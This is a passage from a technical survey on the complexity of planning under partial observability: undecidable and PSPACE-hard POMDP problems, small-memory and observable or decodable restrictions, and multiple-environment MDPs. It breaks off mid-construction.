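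The undecidability theorems do not contradict the result that ε-optimal policies are computable in every computable environment with suitable discounting. An ε-optimal planner only has to find out whether a plan succeeds soon enough to be worth more than ε. It can do this with a finite search, without determining whether an arbitrary machine halts.

Moving γ towards 1 makes an agent more patient. In this example, the optimal discounted value then rises towards the best acceptance probability, which is also the best average reward. A program can approximate the optimal discounted value for each γ below 1, but it can't determine how close γ must be to 1 for that value to be near the limit. Otherwise it could approximate the best average reward, which no program can do.

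The survey's claim does hold for one kind of approximation. Under Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's definition of relative error, an approximation must be positive whenever the optimum is positive. In the stopping game, the optimum is 0 if no word has an acceptance probability above λ, and positive otherwise. Even a very inaccurate relative approximation would distinguish these cases, so none is computable, despite the discounting. This result depends on the negative rewards. Adding 1 to every reward changes no preference but moves the optimum well away from 0, which makes a relative approximation computable.

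*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* could add to the confusion because its overview of results lists infinite-horizon approximation as uncomputable without naming the reward criterion, although the theorem concerns average reward. It also notes, correctly for the discounted case, that exact infinite-horizon algorithms can stop once their policy is within ε of the optimum, and that a program can check this condition.

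### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Restricting the policies can make the problem decidable. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider stationary policies, which always take the same action after the same observation. A POMDP has only finitely many of them. Deciding whether one has a positive value is NP-complete for both discounted and average reward. The problem is in NP because a given policy's value can be computed in polynomial time. However, the best stationary policy may be much worse than the best policy with memory. In a blind POMDP, for example, a stationary policy repeats one action forever.

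Other work restricts the POMDPs. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies those in which, with probability 1, the agent eventually learns the current state exactly. The problem is to decide whether some policy meets an omega-regular specification with probability 1. Omega-regular specifications are a broad class of conditions on infinite runs that includes "visit the charging station infinitely often" and "never enter the stairwell". For POMDPs in general, the problem is undecidable even for very simple omega-regular specifications. *Revelations* gives exact algorithms for two classes of POMDPs, called weakly and strongly revealing.

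In the decidable cases, the algorithm replaces the belief with its support, the set of states with positive probability. A POMDP with ten states has infinitely many possible beliefs but at most 1,023 supports, so the problem becomes an MDP with finitely many states. The button game shows why this fails for POMDPs in general. The supports are the same for x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, but an agent can make a win almost certain only when x = 0.6. If the state regularly becomes known, small differences in probability can't build up without limit.

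This result does not extend to thresholds on expected reward. The stopping game can be changed so that after every letter it ends with probability ½ in a final state that the agent can see, with no reward. The agent then learns the state exactly with probability 1, whatever it does. The change multiplies the expected reward of playing n letters and then stopping by 2⁻ⁿ, which leaves its sign unchanged. Whether some policy has a positive expected reward is therefore still undecidable, with or without discounting.

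Regular revelation can make values easier to approximate, however. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the environment returns to one known starting state with probability at least ρ at every step, and that the agent sees this happen. We can then approximate the best average reward as follows:

1. Choose a guess g for the best average reward and subtract it from every reward.
2. Approximate the highest expected sum of these reduced rewards until the next return. Long stretches without a return are unlikely, so a finite search is accurate enough.
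3. Raise g if the result is clearly positive and lower it if it is clearly negative. Stop if it is within δ of 0.

The sum is exactly 0 when g is the best average reward. Every stretch lasts at least one step, so raising g lowers the sum by at least as much. If the sum is within δ of 0, then g is within δ of the best average reward. Condon and Lipton's automaton never returns to its starting state after accepting or rejecting, because both are permanent.

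According to Fijalkow, leaktight automata were the largest class known as of 2014 for which the value-1 problem is decidable. This class strictly contains the others for which researchers had found algorithms, so the Markov Monoid Algorithm solves the problem for all of them. Researchers did not yet know exactly what the algorithm computes for automata that are not leaktight.

Restricting the words makes some problems decidable but leaves others undecidable. *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (2021) considers PFAs with a single letter, where the agent only decides when to stop. If the number of accepting paths grows at most polynomially with the length of the word, an exponential-time algorithm solves the emptiness problem. The problem is NP-hard even if the number of accepting paths has a fixed upper limit. *Decidability of cutpoint isolation for probabilistic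 finite automata on letter-bounded inputs* (2020) allows several letters but requires them to appear in a fixed order, as in aaabbc. Emptiness remains undecidable for such words, but an algorithm can decide whether acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to a given threshold.

Outside these classes, a program may still solve a particular POMDP. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) compute upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. They reject discounting because it makes late disasters look less likely than they are. Their method selects finitely many beliefs from the infinite set and approximates every other belief by a mixture of the selected ones. This gives a finite MDP whose optimal value is never below the true one. In their nine-state example, some policy reaches the bad state with probability at least 0.65, but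 none reaches it with probability 0.7.

Adding more beliefs to the selection can improve the bound. But no computable scheme of this kind produces upper bounds that converge to the true value for every POMDP. If one did, a program could combine those bounds with the lower bounds from a search through policies to approximate the best probability, which Condon and Lipton's construction rules out.

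## How hard is planning with hidden state over a finite horizon, and what makes it easier?

A program can always find an optimal action in a finite POMDP with a fixed number of steps and rational probabilities, so the question is how much time and memory it needs. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the threshold problem for expected total reward is P-complete if the agent observes the state and PSPACE-complete if it does not.

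When the agent observes the state, a program can work backwards from the last step. The optimal value of state s at step h is

V(s, h) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h + 1)]

When the agent can see the state, planning for 50 states, 5 actions and 20 steps takes about 250,000 multiplications. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that the problem's P-completeness makes an efficient parallel algorithm unlikely, so the steps probably have to be computed one after another. If the state is hidden and the agent receives one of 5 observations after each action, the program has to process 25²⁰ histories, or about 9 × 10²⁷.

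### Why polynomial memory is enough

The tree of histories is exponentially large, but a program can search it one branch at a time. It stores only the path from the root to the current history and, for each step on that path, the belief, the best value found so far among the actions, and the running average over the observations. After finishing a branch, it keeps only the branch's value. The search takes exponential time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps.

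*Quantum POMDPs* (2014) credits Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis with this upper bound and extends it to agents that act on a quantum system. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) applies the same tree traversal to a model in which the reward may depend on what an observer believes. In each case, the program must choose actions during the search because writing down a complete policy may take exponential memory.

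The bound also requires the number of steps to be at most polynomial in the length of the input. A horizon of 1,000,000 steps takes only 20 bits to write.

The α-vector method can need far more memory. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), the number of vectors can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps. An agent choosing only its next action needs the value at a single belief, which the tree search can compute.

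### A formula game with a hidden clause

For the lower bound, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis start from quantified Boolean formulas, whose variables are either true or false. An example is:

there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (y or z) and (not y or not z) and (x or y)

Each bracket is a clause. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The reduction turns a formula into a POMDP that works as follows:

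1. The environment draws one clause at random and never shows it to the agent.
2. It goes through the variables in order. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable. The environment sets each "for every" variable by a coin toss and shows the result.
3. The hidden state records which clause was drawn and whether the values so far satisfy it.
4. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not.

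In the example, the agent can set x to true, look at y and give z the opposite value. All three clauses then hold, so the agent always wins. If the formula began with "there is an x and a z such that for every y", the agent would have to set z before seeing y. One of the first two clauses would then fail for one of the two values of y. The environment draws that clause with probability 1/3, and the coin gives y that value with probability 1/2, so the best policy wins with probability 5/6.

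In general, the optimal value is 1 exactly when the formula is true. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause unsatisfied for some sequence of coin tosses.

Hiding which clause counts forces the agent to satisfy all the clauses. It also keeps the POMDP small, because the state does not have to record the values of all the variables. For 100 clauses and 80 variables, 32,000 states are enough to store the clause, the current position, whether the clause is satisfied, and the last coin toss. Recording the values of all 80 variables would take 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴.

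If the formula has only "there is" variables, the coin tosses disappear and the agent needs no observations. The game then encodes ordinary satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so planning without observations is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a program can check a proposed sequence of actions in polynomial time.

### Observability, horizon and compressed descriptions

So far, the input has listed every state. Many planning problems instead describe a state by the values of variables, and 30 true-or-false variables already give more than a billion states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe each action by one small decision tree per variable. In their example, an attempt to build a sand castle succeeds with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there is none, so the tree for the variable "castle" checks only whether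 the castle already exists and whether there is a moat.

Martin Mundhenk, Judy Goldsmith, Christopher Lusena and Eric Allender classified many variants of the planning problem in 2000. The table shows how the difficulty of the threshold problem depends on what the agent observes, how the input describes the states, and how many steps the agent takes.

| The agent observes | Listed states, polynomially many steps | Compressed states, polynomially many steps | Compressed states, exponentially many steps |
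|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| part of the state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| nothing | NP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with exponential memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof and the time to check it may be exponential. PP contains questions about whether a randomised polynomial-time program answers "yes" more than half the time, and NPᴾᴾ contains problems whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time using answers to such questions. Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions in a compressed environment is PP-complete, and that finding a good sequence is NPᴾᴾ-complete. Even evaluation is hard because the sequence may lead through exponentially many states.

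In the middle column, hiding part of the state doesn't change the complexity class. This is because, in the formula game, a compressed state can record the values of all the variables in little space, so the environment can evaluate the whole formula at the end and doesn't need a hidden clause.

The game also explains the last two entries in the right-hand column. Clause numbers and positions in an exponentially long formula need only polynomially many bits. A compressed POMDP can therefore encode the game for such a formula if a short program can generate the formula's clauses. Deciding whether these formulas are true is EXPSPACE-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if they have only "there is" variables.

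Compressing the states also makes planning harder in fully observed environments when the objective is average reward over an infinite horizon. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* proves that the threshold problem is P-complete when the input lists the states and EXPTIME-complete when the states are compressed. With hidden state, the problem is undecidable in both cases.

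### How far approximation helps

The formula game by itself rules out only very accurate approximations. Suppose a false formula has m clauses and u coin tosses. A policy might fail for only one of the 2ᵘ outcomes of the tosses, and only if the environment has drawn one particular clause, so its value can be as high as 1 − 2⁻ᵘ/m. With 40 tosses and 100 clauses, that is about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1.

In the game without coin tosses, repetition widens the gap in optimal value between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. If no assignment satisfies all 100 clauses, the agent fails each round with probability at least 1/100. Suppose the environment draws a new clause in every round and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent wins 300 rounds in a row. The optimal value is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.99³⁰⁰ (about 0.05) otherwise. If an algorithm could estimate this value to within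 0.4 in polynomial time, P would equal NP. With coin tosses, plain repetition would take exponentially many rounds.

Later work showed that even approximation is hard. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reports that approximating the optimal value to within a constant additive error is PSPACE-hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a policy that earns a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. For policies that use only the current observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even one of above-average value unless P = NP.

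Compression makes approximation hard even without hidden state. The same paper shows that approximating a fully observed compressed MDP to within a constant additive error is EXPTIME-hard. Since P is known to be strictly smaller than EXPTIME, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

An optimal policy can also be hard to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that optimal policies have no polynomial-size description from which a program can quickly read off the next action, unless PSPACE collapses to a much lower class, the polynomial-time counterpart of Sigma-2. The POMDP itself is a short description of its optimal policy, but computing an action from it may take exponential time.

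The collapse would follow because short policies would reduce a formula's long alternation of quantifiers to just two. If every formula game had an optimal policy with a short description that could be evaluated quickly, a formula would be true exactly when there was a short description whose choices satisfied all the clauses for every sequence of coin tosses. Golowich and colleagues extend the result to near-optimal policies. Unless the exponential-time version of this hierarchy collapses, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with even a quasipolynomial-size description (explained below).

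Approximation does help if the number of states S is small and fixed. A program can then plan over a grid of beliefs instead of a tree of histories. Golowich and colleagues give the running time of this classical method as (poly(H)/ε)^S for a horizon of H steps and accuracy ε, where poly(H) is a polynomial in H. For fixed S, this is polynomial in H and 1/ε, but it grows exponentially with S.

### Policies with little memory

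A simple way to reduce the computation is to search only for policies that use little memory. The stationary policies of the previous section, also called memoryless, are the simplest case. A policy with M memory states has a table that gives the next action and next memory state for each pair of observation and current memory state. If the policy doesn't randomise, this table is a short proof that a given reward is achievable. A program can check it by computing the probability of each pair of hidden state and memory state, step by step.

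This puts the threshold problem for total reward over a finite horizon in NP, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reports that the memoryless version is NP-complete. For goals without a time limit, the complexity depends on what the agent must achieve. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare three versions in which the agent has to reach a target state and may randomise its actions:

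| Objective | Any policy | Fixed number of memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward above a threshold, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete (without randomising) |
| Reach the target with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Come arbitrarily close to probability 1 | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Reach the target with at least a given probability | undecidable | ETR-complete |

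The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It appears here because the unknowns in a randomised policy are its action probabilities, which are real numbers. ETR contains NP, but nobody knows whether it is larger. It is therefore unsafe to summarise small-memory planning as NP-complete, since this is not known to hold for the most common question about reaching a target.

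A small example from Asadi and colleagues shows why randomisation matters. An agent that observes nothing starts in state 0 and can wait or commit. Waiting may move it to state 1, where it stays until it commits. Committing in state 1 reaches the target, but committing in state 0 loses for good. Suppose that each wait in state 0 moves the agent with probability ½. A memoryless policy that doesn't randomise either waits forever or commits at once, so it never reaches the target. If the policy commits with probability p at every step, it succeeds with probability

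(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The probability of success is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and 0.998 for p = 0.001. No value of p makes it 1, and at p = 0 it drops to 0. To prove that such problems are in NP, Asadi and colleagues therefore use a certificate that describes a whole family of policies. It assigns each action a rank k and a probability proportional to εᵏ. Here waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1, so the probability of success approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

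Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) asked in *Open Problem* for a method that finds an optimal or nearly optimal randomised memoryless policy for long-run average reward. They noted that the problem is NP-hard in general and suggested looking for mild conditions that make it easier. Rintanen shows that the average-reward problem with compressed states, which is undecidable in general, can be solved in exponential time if the search is restricted to policies of polynomial size.

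The best policy with little memory may be far from Bayes-optimal. If the hidden state includes the identity of the environment, an agent without memory cannot learn. In the example of the door with two keys, whose success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, any memoryless choice of keys succeeds on half of all tries on average if both environments are equally likely.

An agent with two memory states can keep using a key after a success and switch after a failure. In the long run, it uses the better key 80 per cent of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With more memory, it can keep the same count of the evidence as the Bayes-optimal agent, up to a limit. If it has 2m memory states, the count favours the wrong key a fraction 1/(1 + 4ᵐ) of the time.

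| Memory states | Long-run success rate per try |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 0.799 |
| unlimited count | 0.80 |

Here, limiting the policy to ten memory states loses almost no value. But no fixed amount of memory is enough for every POMDP. The waiting agent, for example, has to count its waits if it can't randomise, and each additional wait halves its probability of failure.

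### Observations that separate any two beliefs

Golowich and colleagues restrict the observations instead of the policy. They point out that in the simpler NP-hardness proof, the agent sees nothing at all, which is unusual in practice. Their condition uses the distance between two probability distributions, defined as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

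distance between the predicted observations ≥ γ × distance between b and b′

For example, suppose a sensor shows the true state with probability ½ and a state chosen uniformly at random otherwise. The random readings have the same distribution under both beliefs and cancel, so the distance is exactly halved and γ = ½. The condition does not restrict how the state changes.

For a γ-observable POMDP with S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, Golowich and colleagues find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the optimum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The running time is about

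H · (O · A)ᴸ, with L = C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴

where C is a constant. For fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. At a size of 1,000, a function such as n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The algorithm plans as if the agent remembered only its last L actions and observations. To estimate the current belief, it assumes that all states were equally likely L steps ago and updates from there. It then works backwards from the last step, as in a fully observed MDP, but with these short histories in place of states.

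This works because the effect of a wrong starting belief fades. Let D(b, b′) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far b′ is from the true belief b. A transition can never increase it. An observation changes its expected value to

D(b, b′) − D(predicted observations under b, predicted observations under b′)

Observability makes the second term positive whenever the beliefs differ. This argument alone gives convergence so slow that the agent would have to remember more steps than the horizon contains. Golowich and colleagues prove exponential convergence with a finer analysis that uses a different divergence in one part.

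The theorem describes how the running time grows, but its proved constants are much too large for a practical planner. In the proof, each step multiplies the expected value of a distance measure by at most 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰. For γ = ½, this bound takes about 10¹³ steps to halve. Real beliefs may converge much faster.

The guarantee is also weaker than ε-optimality as defined here, because the estimated beliefs are accurate only on average, so the policy may choose badly after an unlikely history. As with heuristic search, the agent can fix this by replanning from its exact current belief at every step, in this case with a tolerance of ε/H.

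### Why quasipolynomial time is necessary

A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely even for observable POMDPs, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(n)) time whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause is satisfiable. Here o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

Golowich and colleagues use the repeated satisfiability game with a sensor that shows the full state, including the clause, with probability γ and a random state otherwise. Each action sets a block of √(γn) variables, so a round takes √(n/γ) steps. With n = 400 and γ = ¼, the agent sets 10 variables at a time for 40 steps. All 40 observations are uninformative with probability 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. In those rounds, the agent knows nothing about the clause, so it can lose if the formula is unsatisfiable. Enough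 rounds then bring the probability of winning them all below ½.

Let K be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The construction makes log K roughly proportional to √(γn), so n is roughly proportional to (log K)²/γ. An algorithm that estimated the optimal value to within 0.1 in time K to the power o(log K/γ) would contradict the hypothesis. For fixed γ and ε, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to the constant in the exponent, but the upper bound has γ⁴ where the lower bound has γ.

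It isn't enough that any two individual states produce clearly different observations. Suppose there are four symbols and three clauses. Each clause has two hidden states, and each state shows one of two symbols with equal probability:

| Clause | First state shows | Second state shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two states differ in at least half of their observation probability. But if the environment chooses between a clause's two states by a fair coin at every step, all four symbols are equally likely for every clause, and the agent learns nothing about which clause it is. Golowich and colleagues use larger versions of this table to prove that planning can still require close to exponential time. (They leave the new coin toss at each step implicit. Without it, repeated observations would reveal the clause.)

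### Observations that allow a good guess

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition, ρ-decodability. A decoder is a rule, possibly randomised, that guesses the hidden state from a single observation. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if, at every step, some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. For example, if every observation is compatible with at most m states, guessing uniformly among them gives ρ = 1/m.

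They find a policy within ε of the optimal expected total reward in time

polynomial × (C₁ · A · O · S · H/ε)ᴸ, with L = C₂ · log(C₃ · H/ε)/ρ

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The proof treats each guess as if it came from one of two sources. With probability ρ/2, the guess comes from a source that always gives the true state. Otherwise it comes from a source that may be wrong. The agent cannot tell which source it was, but in a long enough run of steps the reliable source has almost certainly spoken at least once.

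If the agent knew when the state was last revealed, it could start from that state and compute its exact belief from the later actions and observations. Since it doesn't know, its belief is a weighted average of one such belief for each possible time. The algorithm stores the last L steps and the weights, which it rounds to a grid. The weights summarize whatever still matters from earlier steps.

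Storing the weights lets the method work where short memory fails. Dobson and colleagues construct an environment with two groups of n states each, in which the agent never leaves its group. Half of all observations give no information about the group, and the rest are like tosses of a coin whose bias depends on the group. For n = 10,000, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5025 in one group and 0.4975 in the other. An agent needs on the order of n observations to overcome a wrong prior about the group. Yet the environment is decodable with a ρ that doesn't depend on n.

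Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least γ²/9, so the theorem covers the earlier result, although Golowich and colleagues' algorithm is faster for long horizons. The lower bound also applies to decodable POMDPs, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm runs in time K to the power o(log K) for fixed ρ and an error of 0.1. Decodability is easier to check than observability, because a linear programme finds the best ρ and its decoder in polynomial time, whereas Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ is NP-hard.

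The new algorithm is no more practical than the old one. For ρ = ½, 1,000 steps and ε = 1, the proof uses the last 61 steps. With four states, two actions and two observations, this allows for about 10⁷³ recent histories.

### What the observation conditions exclude

Observability requires every observation to help distinguish any two hidden states, whatever the agent has just done. This excludes environments in which the agent gets no information unless it takes an action specifically to gather it. In the first example of a Bayes mixture, action A gives the same reward in both environments, so the observation that follows doesn't distinguish them and γ is 0. The door with two keys isn't observable either, because "outside" looks the same in both environments. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states.

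Some of these cases satisfy decodability. In the door example, the agent can see whether it is inside or outside and can guess the environment by a coin toss, so ρ is ½. More generally, any list of k fully observed MDPs forms a POMDP with ρ at least 1/k, even though the hidden part of its state never changes. Decodability therefore allows for information that may be hard to get, as long as only a few hidden possibilities look alike.

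If many states produce the same observation, the theorem no longer gives a fast algorithm. Suppose a treasure lies under one of 1,000 tiles, and the agent learns nothing about where it is until digging. A single observation is compatible with 1,000 states, so ρ is at most 1/1,000 and L is 500 times as large as for the door. The same problem arises in the formula game with its hidden clause. At each position, up to twice as many states as there are clauses produce the same observation, so ρ shrinks as the formula grows.

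## Is the problem easier when the unknown environment is one of a fixed list?

In many planning problems, the agent sees the current state at every step, and the only thing it doesn't know is which environment it is in. That environment stays the same throughout. For goals without a time limit, this makes planning much easier than in a general POMDP, and several undecidable problems become decidable. Planning for exact expected reward over a limited number of steps, however, remains PSPACE-complete.

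### A list of MDPs, one of which is real

A multiple-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them is the true environment throughout, and the agent does not know which. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). With a prior over the list, it describes a Bayesian learner with a finite class of MDPs. Multi-model, hidden-model and latent MDPs are similar models. Examples from van der Vegt and colleagues include guessing a fixed password and steering a robot around obstacles whose positions are unknown.

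The product construction turns a fixed list of environments into a POMDP in which the agent never has to reconsider an environment it has excluded. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, call this property monotonic information gain. In a general POMDP, the agent may have to reconsider a hidden state it excluded one step earlier, because the state may have changed.

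Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, use a pack of 52 cards to illustrate two ways of learning. In one game, a card is missing. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and then has one chance to name the missing card. It wins with probability 1 if it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average.

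In the other game, the pack contains a duplicate of one card, which the agent must name. No look rules out any card, but the duplicated card is twice as likely to come up as each of the others. If all cards are equally likely at the start to be the duplicated one, and card i has come up cᵢ times, its posterior probability is proportional to 2^cᵢ. The best guess is therefore the card that has come up most often, and after 2,700 looks it is right with probability above 0.99. More looks bring this probability closer to 1, but never to 1.

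### Goals for which the prior is irrelevant

Most papers on these lists ask for a policy that works in every environment, whereas a Bayesian agent maximises an average. If a policy succeeds with probability pᵢ in environment i, which has prior weight wᵢ, the Bayesian average is

w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂ + … + wₖ · pₖ

As noted earlier, this is 1 exactly if every pᵢ is 1. A similar argument applies to success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. If the average probability of failure is at most δ, the probability of failure in environment i is at most δ/wᵢ. For example, if the smallest weight is 0.01, an average failure probability of at most 0.00001 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.001 in every environment. Conversely, if the agent fails with probability at most ε in every environment, its average failure probability is also at most ε. Success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 are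 therefore achievable on average exactly when they are achievable in all the environments at once, whatever the positive weights are.

The list has to be finite to guarantee a success probability arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment. Suppose a password is a positive whole number i with prior weight 2⁻ⁱ, and the agent must announce in advance how many guesses it will make. With N guesses, it can succeed with average probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. But however it chooses N, even at random, its probability of success when the password is i goes to zero as i grows.

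### Numerical thresholds and the least favourable prior

The agent can sometimes reach a threshold between 0 and 1 on average but not in the worst case. An example is a threshold of 0.6 in the door example with one try left and weight 0.8 on environment 1.

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that over a finite horizon, the best worst-case value equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors. In the door example, if environment 1 has prior weight w, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of 0.2 + 0.6w and 0.8 − 0.6w. This is lowest at w = ½, where it equals 0.5, so the best worst-case value is also 0.5. With k environments, an agent can achieve the best worst-case value by choosing at random among at most k deterministic policies.

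This need for randomisation explains a disagreement about how to classify multiple-environment MDPs. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe them as a subclass of POMDPs, but Chatterjee and colleagues reject this description because worst-case planning may require random choices and POMDP planning never requires them. The list is a POMDP if it comes with a prior, and otherwise is equivalent to one only for goals for which the prior is irrelevant.

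### Results for goals without a time limit

The main results concern four problems:

- **Almost-sure reachability.** Can the agent reach a target state with probability 1 in every environment?
- **Almost-sure Rabin objectives.** A Rabin objective is a list of pairs of state sets, B and a subset C of B. The agent succeeds if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays in B forever and visits C infinitely often. Can it do so with probability 1 in every environment?
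- **Limit-sure parity objectives.** Every state has a number, and the agent succeeds if the lowest number that it sees infinitely often is even. Can it bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment?
- **The gap problem for parity objectives.** The input includes a threshold α and a margin ε. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some policy succeeds with probability at least α in every environment, and "no" if every policy falls below α − ε in at least one of them. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

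| Problem | Fixed number of MDPs | Any number of MDPs | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure reachability | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure Rabin | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Limit-sure parity | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Gap problem for parity | double exponential space; NP-hard for two MDPs | double exponential space | undecidable |

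van der Vegt and colleagues proved the PSPACE result for reachability, Suilen and colleagues the one for Rabin objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues the results for limit-sure parity and the gap problem with any number of environments. Raskin and Sankur had already solved the parity problems for two environments.

### Environments the agent can exclude with certainty

The algorithms for success with probability 1 rely on transitions that are possible in some environments but not in others. When the agent observes such a transition, its list of possible environments becomes shorter. Chatterjee and colleagues use this as follows:

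1. For each such transition, the algorithm solves the problem for the shorter list, starting from the state after the transition.
2. It replaces that state with a win if the shorter problem has a solution, and with a loss if it does not.
3. In each environment separately, it finds the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1, and keeps those that work in all of them.
4. It removes every state from which the agent might be forced out of this set, and repeats step 3 with the remaining states until nothing changes.

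From any remaining state, the agent can try the plan for environment 1 for a while, then the plan for environment 2, and so on. None of these attempts takes it outside the set, so it can always try again. With probability 1, it eventually either reaches a region where one of the plans succeeds or rules out an environment and continues with a shorter list.

In a three-card version of the missing-card game, seeing card 1 leaves environments 2 and 3 possible. Seeing card 2 as well leaves only environment 3, where naming card 3 wins. The algorithm solves these shorter problems first and uses the answers to solve the full game.

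A list of k environments has 2ᵏ possible sublists, but each recursive call of the algorithm works on a shorter list, so at most k calls are open at once. The algorithm therefore needs only polynomial memory if it recomputes answers instead of storing them. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that the policy itself may need exponential memory.

### Environments the agent can only make unlikely

To come arbitrarily close to certainty, the agent can also learn from frequencies. Suppose that a transition has probability 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.6 in environment 2. The agent tries the action many times and chooses the environment whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. If the probabilities differ by at least η, the number of trials that keeps the chance of error below ε is

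2 · ln(2/ε)/η²

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,060 trials. (Chatterjee and colleagues have 1/ε in place of 2/ε, which allows for errors in only one direction.)

The agent must be able to repeat the trial without risking its goal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look at the regions in which the agent could move around indefinitely while keeping success within reach. In each region, one of three things is true:

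- **The agent can stay there in every environment, but some transition probabilities differ.** It samples one of these transitions and splits the list into two shorter ones.
- **In some environment, the agent would eventually leave.** If it is still there after a long time, it drops that environment from the list at a small risk of error.
- **The agent can stay there in every environment, and all probabilities are the same.** There is nothing left to learn. If success arbitrarily close to 1 is possible from there, then success with probability 1 is possible too.

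For example, a button might ring a bell with probability ½ per press in environment 1 and never in environment 2. After 20 silent presses, the agent can drop environment 1 and assume that it is in environment 2, because the probability of 20 silent presses in a row in environment 1 is less than one in a million.

Whenever the agent learns something, it removes at least one environment from the list, so the recursion again has at most k levels and needs polynomial memory. This argument fails for the undecidable button game described earlier, because the environment chooses a new hidden track in every round and evidence about one track is useless for the next.

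### Approximating the probability of success

In a general POMDP, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of ever reaching a target. For a list of MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any policy can be replaced by one with finite memory whose probability of success differs by at most ε in every environment. A program can compute in advance how much memory is enough, and their algorithm for the gap problem searches the policies with that much memory.

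Their theorem concerns the worst case, but the imitation argument also works with a prior. If the probability of success changes by at most ε in every environment, any weighted average of these probabilities also changes by at most ε. A program can therefore approximate the best prior-weighted probability of success by searching the same policies for the highest average. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) analyses the prior-weighted value directly. One of its proofs splits each run at the first transition whose probability differs between environments. Up to that point, the history is equally likely in every environment, so the weights on the environments stay the same.

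### Why a deadline removes the advantage

If the agent has only a limited number of steps, it can't repeat every trial until it is nearly certain. A variant of the formula game from the previous section shows that maximising prior-weighted reward is then PSPACE-hard. The original game hid both the clause and whether it was satisfied. In a list of MDPs, only the clause can be hidden:

1. There is one environment for each clause. The visible state contains the current position in the formula and the last value.
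2. The agent and visible coin tosses set the variables as in the original game.
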